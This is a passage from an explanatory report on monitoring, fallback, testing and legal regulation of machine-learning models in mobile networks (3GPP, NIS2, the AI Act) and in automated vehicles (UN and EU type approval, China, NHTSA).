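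Fallback is more complicated when two models work as a pair. In CSI compression, a model on the phone shortens the report and another in the base station reconstructs it, so both sides have to switch methods together. The phone also can't easily check the result, because the larger reconstruction model is in the base station. A draft plan for follow-on work lists pairing these models and monitoring their performance among the things 3GPP has to specify.

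The network also has to decide when to return to the model. The draft study suggests running the inactive model in the background and comparing its predictions with measurements, or using results from other phones. Returning after a single good score could make the network switch back and forth, so the operator might require more consecutive good scores to restore the model than bad scores to remove it.

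#### Testing the fallback before phones go on sale

3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025) covers tests for phones and base stations. Its sponsors, which include phone makers, network vendors and test companies, propose using the conventional method's performance as the baseline. They also propose considering requirements for monitoring, switching and fallback, including how long these may take. They want to prevent phones from passing the test and then performing poorly in real use.

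The proposal defaults to static scenarios, in which the type of channel and the signal quality stay fixed. These make results easier to repeat, but they do not show how a phone reacts when a train enters a tunnel. The proposal also allows scenarios with changing conditions where a particular use needs them. Fallback is a good candidate because a test of it has to make the model fail.

A draft of 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG* for September 2025 listed the performance part of the Release 19 work as 25% complete, with a target completion date of March 2026. At a meeting in 2026, 3GPP was still correcting the physical layer specification's clauses on AI reports.

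### When a good indicator hides harm

An SGCS of 0.64 reduces the phone's signal strength by about 1.9 decibels. A user next to the base station won't notice the loss, but a user at the edge of coverage may lose a call. An operator who sets the threshold where average throughput starts to fall applies the same threshold to both users.

The draft study compares four kinds of indicator for monitoring beam prediction: the accuracy of the model, the performance of the link, changes in the distribution of inputs or outputs, and a comparison of predicted with measured signal strength. Only the second directly reflects link performance, and it does not directly reflect the model's accuracy. Changes in distribution directly reflect neither. None of the four distinguishes a dropped emergency call from a slow download.

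A cell's average can hide bad scores on a few phones, such as those on a passing train, so the operator needs a threshold for each phone. Even those thresholds can miss short failures. Suppose reflections from a new building disturb the predictions for each car at one junction for only 160 milliseconds. With a check every 40 milliseconds, the phone in each car gets four bad scores in a row. A rule that requires five would never trigger an alarm, even if ten thousand cars a day had the problem. The operator would find it only by collecting the scores and sorting them by location.

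#### A bad score from a good model

A model can score poorly without being at fault. Huang and colleagues point out that prediction accuracy can fall when the signal weakens, even if the model still represents the channel properly.

Suppose the channel is (1, 0) and the model predicts exactly that, but noise changes the measurement to (1, 0.5). The score is then 1/1.25, or 0.80, even though the prediction is perfect. With a threshold of 0.85, the network would reject the model. The fallback might not help either, because ordinary CSI reports depend on the same noisy measurements. Retraining could make the model worse by training it to reproduce noise.

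One solution is to test the conventional method at the same times as the model. If both get worse, the cause is probably the signal. If only the model gets worse, it probably no longer fits its surroundings. The draft study includes a similar comparison for CSI compression, using additional conventional reports. The better diagnosis requires more signalling.

#### Models that affect each other

Suppose an energy-saving model switches off cell A at night. Its phones move to cell B, and a load-balancing model relieves the extra load by moving some of them to cell C, which is farther away and gives them a weaker connection. Some calls drop during that second move. Both models may still be meeting their targets, because the first is scored on energy saved and the second on how evenly the load is spread, and neither score counts dropped calls.

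Base stations can exchange predictions, measurements and feedback for such models. However, 3GPP specifies that these messages do not include the intended use of the data, and that the interfaces between parts of the radio network do not carry indicators of a model's performance. So if cell C relies on cell B's load forecasts, B can't notify C over these interfaces that B's model has started to perform badly, but C could compare the forecasts with the load that B later reports.

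The operator should also test the models together and limit their combined effects, such as the number of times a phone changes cells during one call.

#### Vendors who see only one side

The phone maker knows how it trained the channel predictor, but the base station collects the predictor's scores and decides whether to keep using the predictor. If the scores are poor around one antenna mast, the network vendor can locate the problem, and the phone maker may know its cause. 3GPP does not specify the algorithms or models, so the two companies have to arrange any further exchange of information themselves.

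A change in the network can also break a model on the phone, or vice versa. The draft study uses the term "additional conditions" for assumptions made in training that are not among the phone's declared capabilities. An operator's antenna setup could be one. If the operator tilts the antennas, predictions may get worse on every phone of a certain type in the area. The study suggests giving phones information about such conditions, but warns that it may be proprietary.

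Retraining a phone's model is slower than switching it off. Huang and colleagues describe updates of a few kilobytes that the network could send to adjust part of the model. According to the draft study, existing radio control messages can carry at most 45 kilobytes, so a large model would have to be sent another way. The study did not determine whether 3GPP needs a standard way to deliver models to phones. In the meantime, the network can fall back at once and leave the repair to the phone maker.

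### Following a model through the management system

The operator's management system can combine information that individual base stations do not exchange. ETSI's text of TS 28.105, which also covers training, has clauses on three tasks that follow deployment.

- **Inference performance** covers the evaluation of a running model. The consumer, here the operator, can use a policy to select the measurements.
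- **Update control** covers both the availability of new models or capabilities and the events that trigger an update.
- **Inference history** covers the tracking of a model's outputs together with their context.

For the energy-saving model, the operator could select failed emergency calls as one of the measurements, along with energy use and the share of calls that connect. A rise in failures could then trigger an update even if the other two figures looked normal. The operator should suspend the model first, because training and testing a replacement may take days.

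The history would help the operator find the cause. Suppose the model switched off cells 6,000 times in a month, and in 50 cases an emergency call failed in the same area soon afterwards. If 45 of those cases involved the same two cells, the operator could immediately exclude them from the model's control and investigate how emergency calls depend on them. From the overall failure rate alone, the operator could tell that something was wrong, but not which cells to leave on.

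## What the law requires in each industry

A history of a model's outputs helps a mobile operator decide which cells to leave on. 3GPP doesn't require anyone to keep this history, but a law can. The two industries come under very different laws. In Europe, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it can sell a self-driving car, while a mobile operator can install a new model without approval.

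### Standards, harmonised standards and regulations

A company follows a voluntary standard, such as ISO/PAS 8800, because it chooses to or because a customer's contract demands it.

A harmonised standard has more legal weight. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it in support of a particular EU law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method satisfies the law. The letters EN in a standard's name don't mean that it is harmonised, so an operator that relies on ETSI's EN 304 223 can't assume from the name alone that this presumption applies.

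UN vehicle regulations bind the countries that apply them, and EU implementing regulations apply directly in every member state. In China, standards with the prefix GB are compulsory, while those with the prefix GB/T are only recommendations.

Binding rules sometimes draw on voluntary standards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses a method from ISO 26262 to judge how critical a simulation tool is. This doesn't oblige the manufacturer to conform to the whole standard.

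### The UN rules on automated driving and updates

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two texts because countries check cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the second group is expected to start adopting all or part of the global text, but it can decline if it explains why in writing.

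Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Japan's representative described them this way to the UN forum, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page that tracks the drafting. The law firm Sidley makes a similar point in *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) about the draft global text, which says that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but sets no quantitative performance requirements. Two manufacturers could therefore meet it with very different miss rates for stop signs, as they could under ISO/PAS 8800. Where an authority has to approve the vehicle, it can at least reject the weaker safety case.

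A guidance document will explain the two texts, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the draft as introducing no new obligations, so the guidance can't supply the missing numbers.

Training data are still under discussion. Japan asked governments and companies what end-to-end driving systems need from regulation, including on training data and retraining. One common view, according to GlobalAutoRegs, was that Regulation No. 185 already generally applies to such systems. Japan now proposes to discuss whether to amend the regulation or its guidance. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group has asked for a mandate to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

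UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. For each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything an authority has approved, record which software goes into which cars, and make sure that an interrupted update leaves the car safe. A UN paper on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, applies this to trained models. According to the paper, regulated safety systems do not keep learning in customers' cars, and retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again before a controlled update.

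Draft UN guidance from 2023 was less strict. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it said that AI updates shall not "significantly modify certified functions" without renewed certification. Which updates need renewed certification therefore depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. If a retrained detector misses fewer signs overall but more of the partly hidden ones, as in the earlier example, a manufacturer could call the change a minor improvement while an authority could call it a new hazard.

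### EU type approval

The EU regulation of 2022 covers vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. (A separate UN regulation, No. 157, covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways.) At first, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year (Europalov). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules, and Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that this lifted the limit for automated valet parking.

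#### Safety management and targets

The manufacturer must have a safety management system that covers design, testing, release and operation. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must also use contracts or other arrangements to ensure that its suppliers manage safety properly. For example, a carmaker that buys a sign detector must ensure that the supplier has a proper process for testing it.

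The regulation defines operational safety in terms close to those of ISO 21448 and gives false and missed detections as examples of functional insufficiencies. A manufacturer must show that such insufficiencies don't create unreasonable risk. The regulation measures that risk against human driving in comparable conditions.

It also requires the system to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h when the vehicle is travelling at up to 60 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian at first, the system must reduce the impact speed by at least 20 km/h. These limits apply to the vehicle, and engineers still have to work out what they mean for the model.

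For overall safety, the regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer may justify another measure. By the rule of three, showing that vehicles meet this limit through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years to accumulate those hours. The authority therefore has to rely mainly on the manufacturer's documents, its own spot checks and tests, and what happens after approval.

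#### Training data

The performance requirements in the regulation's second annex do not mention training data. The documentation rules require a manufacturer to describe its data processing if it uses "continuous learning algorithms". This requirement does not cover a detector that learns only at the factory, even if the manufacturer retrains it every month.

The rules for simulators are more explicit. A manufacturer must document the data it used to validate a simulation model, describe important aspects of the data's quality and show that the data cover the functions the simulator is meant to reproduce. An authority could reasonably ask for the same information about the images used to develop a sign detector, since it has to check that the manufacturer's validation is robust, but it would have to base the request on the general duty to demonstrate safety.

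#### Records and reports

The vehicle must record 17 kinds of event, including collisions, emergency manoeuvres, system failures and stops in a safe state. Each record includes the time, position and software version, so investigators can compare a retrained model with its predecessor.

A misread speed limit sign is not one of the 17 events the car must record, so if the car passes a 30 km/h sign at 50 km/h without incident, it need not record anything. The error doesn't count as a failure either, because the regulation defines a failure as the result of a fault, and nothing has broken.

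Besides downloading these records, manufacturers must collect data from vehicles and other sources, analyse incidents that the driving system caused, and report relevant occurrences to the approval authority, the market surveillance authorities and the Commission. A manufacturer could find the misread signs by randomly sampling its recordings, but would not find them if it waited for accidents.

### China and the United States

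China's mandatory standard, GB 44721, covers cars, buses and trucks with level 3 or 4 systems. It will apply to new types from July 2027 and, according to GlobalAutoRegs, to all types from July 2028. In China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), the industry ministry says manufacturers must improve safety assurance throughout a product's life and test their systems in simulation, on test grounds and on roads. A level 3 car must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. The article does not cover training data or incident reports. China's representative told the UN working group that the standard builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions, so it may be stricter than that text on both.

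American manufacturers certify that their cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA, the road safety agency, does not approve a car before it goes on sale. The standards cover parts such as brakes and lamps but set no limit on how often a car may misread a speed limit sign. NHTSA's main power applies after sale, when a manufacturer must recall a car that has a safety defect, even if the remedy is a software update. In February 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars, partly because their driving software could respond insufficiently to changes in the posted speed limit, and sent the correction over the air.

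NHTSA also collects incident reports for automated driving and level 2 driver assistance. In 2026 it asked to renew this collection for three years, with fewer demands on companies and more focus on safety-critical information. These reports concern crashes, so they will not reveal a detector that often misreads signs but has not caused a crash.

Self-certification lets a manufacturer correct a dangerous model quickly, but it also means that nobody outside the company has to examine the new version before it reaches the road. Adopting the global text would add a safety case requirement to American law. NHTSA has asked for comments on whether the draft conflicts with existing federal standards and how it would affect innovation.

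### Network law in Europe and Australia

In the EU, the European Electronic Communications Code of 2018 requires providers of voice services to take all necessary measures to ensure uninterrupted access to emergency services. The duty concerns the result, so it applies whether a firewall upgrade or a trained model cuts off the calls.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive of 2022, requires important companies, including mobile operators, to manage risks to their networks. Their measures must cover incident handling, business continuity, the supply chain, and system development and maintenance. The directive also covers accidents, because its definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service, with or without an attacker.

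An operator must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. An operator that doesn't count failed emergency calls separately could therefore learn of an outage hours late, as Optus did, and still meet the 24-hour deadline.

The directive sets no requirements for training data and does not make operators announce a new model. An authority could ask whether an operator's risk management covered the model, but the operator would choose the tests.

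#### The proposed changes

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive as regards simplification measures* (January 2026) would amend NIS2 and aims to simplify compliance. The amendments would complement a planned single entry point for incident reports. The law firm COBALT expects that companies will need to report in more detail. If companies had to describe the cause of an incident in enough detail on the new forms, regulators could begin to count the outages that models cause.

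A proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act would require operators to phase out high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of 5G networks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026). Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* puts the maximum fine for breaking the supply chain rules at 7% of worldwide turnover. A proposed Digital Networks Act would also make compliance a condition for operating a network.

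These proposals are about who supplies the equipment. They could still affect safety, because an operator that replaces its base stations may also replace the machine learning models that came with them. It would then need to check how the new models treat emergency calls.

#### Australia

Australian law also regulates the result by letting the regulator, ACMA, penalise carriers when emergency calls fail. Optus paid more than A$12 million after its 2023 outage, in which 2,145 people could not reach the emergency number.

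A duty of this kind covers any new technology without an amendment and gives an operator a financial reason to test its models. But the penalty comes after callers have gone without help, and the second large outage happened less than two years after the first.

### How the EU AI Act separates the two industries

The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems. It treats a safety-related model in a car and one in a mobile network differently.

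Vehicles under type approval are on the Act's list of products that already have their own detailed laws. A model that serves as a safety component in a car can count as high-risk, but the Act's main duties do not apply to it directly. Instead, when the Commission adopts new rules under the vehicle laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act sets no deadline for this and does not specify how closely the vehicle rules must match those requirements. The Commission does not have to consider the Act's duties on monitoring and incident reports, so for cars these duties will continue to come from type approval.

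The arrangement makes sense because one authority can assess the whole vehicle and a carmaker doesn't have to satisfy two sets of rules for the same brake function. The drawback is that binding EU requirements on a car's training data depend on a future decision by the Commission.

The Act lists AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, including public mobile networks, or in managing road traffic. A camera model that warns drivers about people on the road could therefore be high-risk if a road authority installs it on a pole, while the same model inside a car would be subject to vehicle law.

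The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it into service under its own name, rather than on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| Subject | What the AI Act requires for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Data | Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose; the provider must examine where they came from and what is missing |
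| Logging | The system must record events automatically throughout its life; provider and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| Monitoring | The provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance in use |
| Serious incidents | The provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware, within 10 if somebody has died, and within two if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption |

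The Act's data requirement goes further than 3GPP's TS 28.105, which only lets a consumer ask for representative data. But the Act doesn't set a threshold either, so a provider still has to decide how many emergency calls the data must include to be "sufficiently" representative.

#### Later dates and unfinished standards

An amending law postponed these duties in 2026. It was published on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties for listed uses, including critical infrastructure, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

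The delay was mainly meant to allow time to put the necessary standards and other support in place, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The Commission had originally asked the European standards bodies to deliver harmonised standards by April 2025. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the bodies were still developing the standards in late November 2026, when the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

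Transparency matters because these standards will specify much of what the law leaves open. If a harmonised standard explained how to check that data are representative, a provider that followed it would get the presumption of conformity. If the standard isn't ready by December 2027, the duties will still apply and each provider will have to justify its own method. Carmakers gain less from these standards, because following a harmonised standard under the AI Act gives no presumption of conformity with type approval.

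### Two retrained models under EU law

Suppose a company retrains the sign detector in a level 4 shuttle and sends the update over the air, and a mobile operator retrains a load-balancing model.

| | Sign detector | Load-balancing model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | The manufacturer assesses whether the update affects the type approval; if so, the authority has to examine the change | None; if the model is high-risk, its provider must complete a conformity assessment from December 2027 |
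| Records | Software version, affected vehicles and the assessment of the update; events during driving | Evidence of risk management under NIS2; automatic logs if the model is high-risk |
| Reports afterwards | Relevant occurrences, to the vehicle authorities and the Commission | Significant incidents under NIS2; serious incidents under the AI Act if the model is high-risk |

#### The sign detector

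The manufacturer first decides whether the new weights change an approved function. The regulation requires a new software identification when a change alters a unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". The required functions include detecting and responding to traffic signs, and retraining nearly always changes some of the detector's outputs. It is safer to treat every retraining as a relevant change and show the authority separate results for snow, night and hidden signs.

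A carmaker could object that this would delay corrections, because a detector that misreads signs in snow would stay on the road while the authority examined its replacement. The carmaker can reduce the delay by agreeing with the authority in advance on the tests each new version must pass, and can switch the function off in snow in the meantime.

If the detector is in a level 2 car, UN Regulation No. 171 applies instead, and the driver remains responsible for driving. The manufacturer still has to manage the update under Regulation No. 156. In the United States, the manufacturer could send the same update without approval, but it would have to report a recall if the update corrected a safety defect.

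#### The load-balancing model

The AI Act's main duties apply only if the model is a safety component. The text adopted in 2024 defines this as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A model that can cut off emergency calls seems to fit the second part of this definition. But the Act's introduction describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. An operator could argue that a load-balancing model is not a safety component because load balancing is part of running a network.

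For an ordinary load-balancing model, the operator probably has the better argument, because nobody intends the model to protect anyone. That argument is much weaker if the operator also uses the model to keep capacity free for emergency calls. In either case, the operator needs to know how the model affects emergency calls before it can defend its classification of the model.

It can also be unclear who the provider is. Suppose a vendor's software retrains the model at the operator's request, partly on the operator's data. Under the AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The operator might then have to account for the training data, although the 3GPP training report has no field for describing data that the vendor added. Operators can avoid this problem with a contract that requires the vendor to describe the data fully.

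Retraining does not always require a new conformity assessment. If the provider planned a change in advance and included it in the first assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification. A provider could assess a monthly retraining process once, with fixed limits for dropped calls and failed emergency calls, and repeat the assessment only if it changed the process or the limits. If a model is already in service when the duties begin, the duties apply only after a significant change in its design. The Act does not specify whether new weights in the same neural network are such a change.
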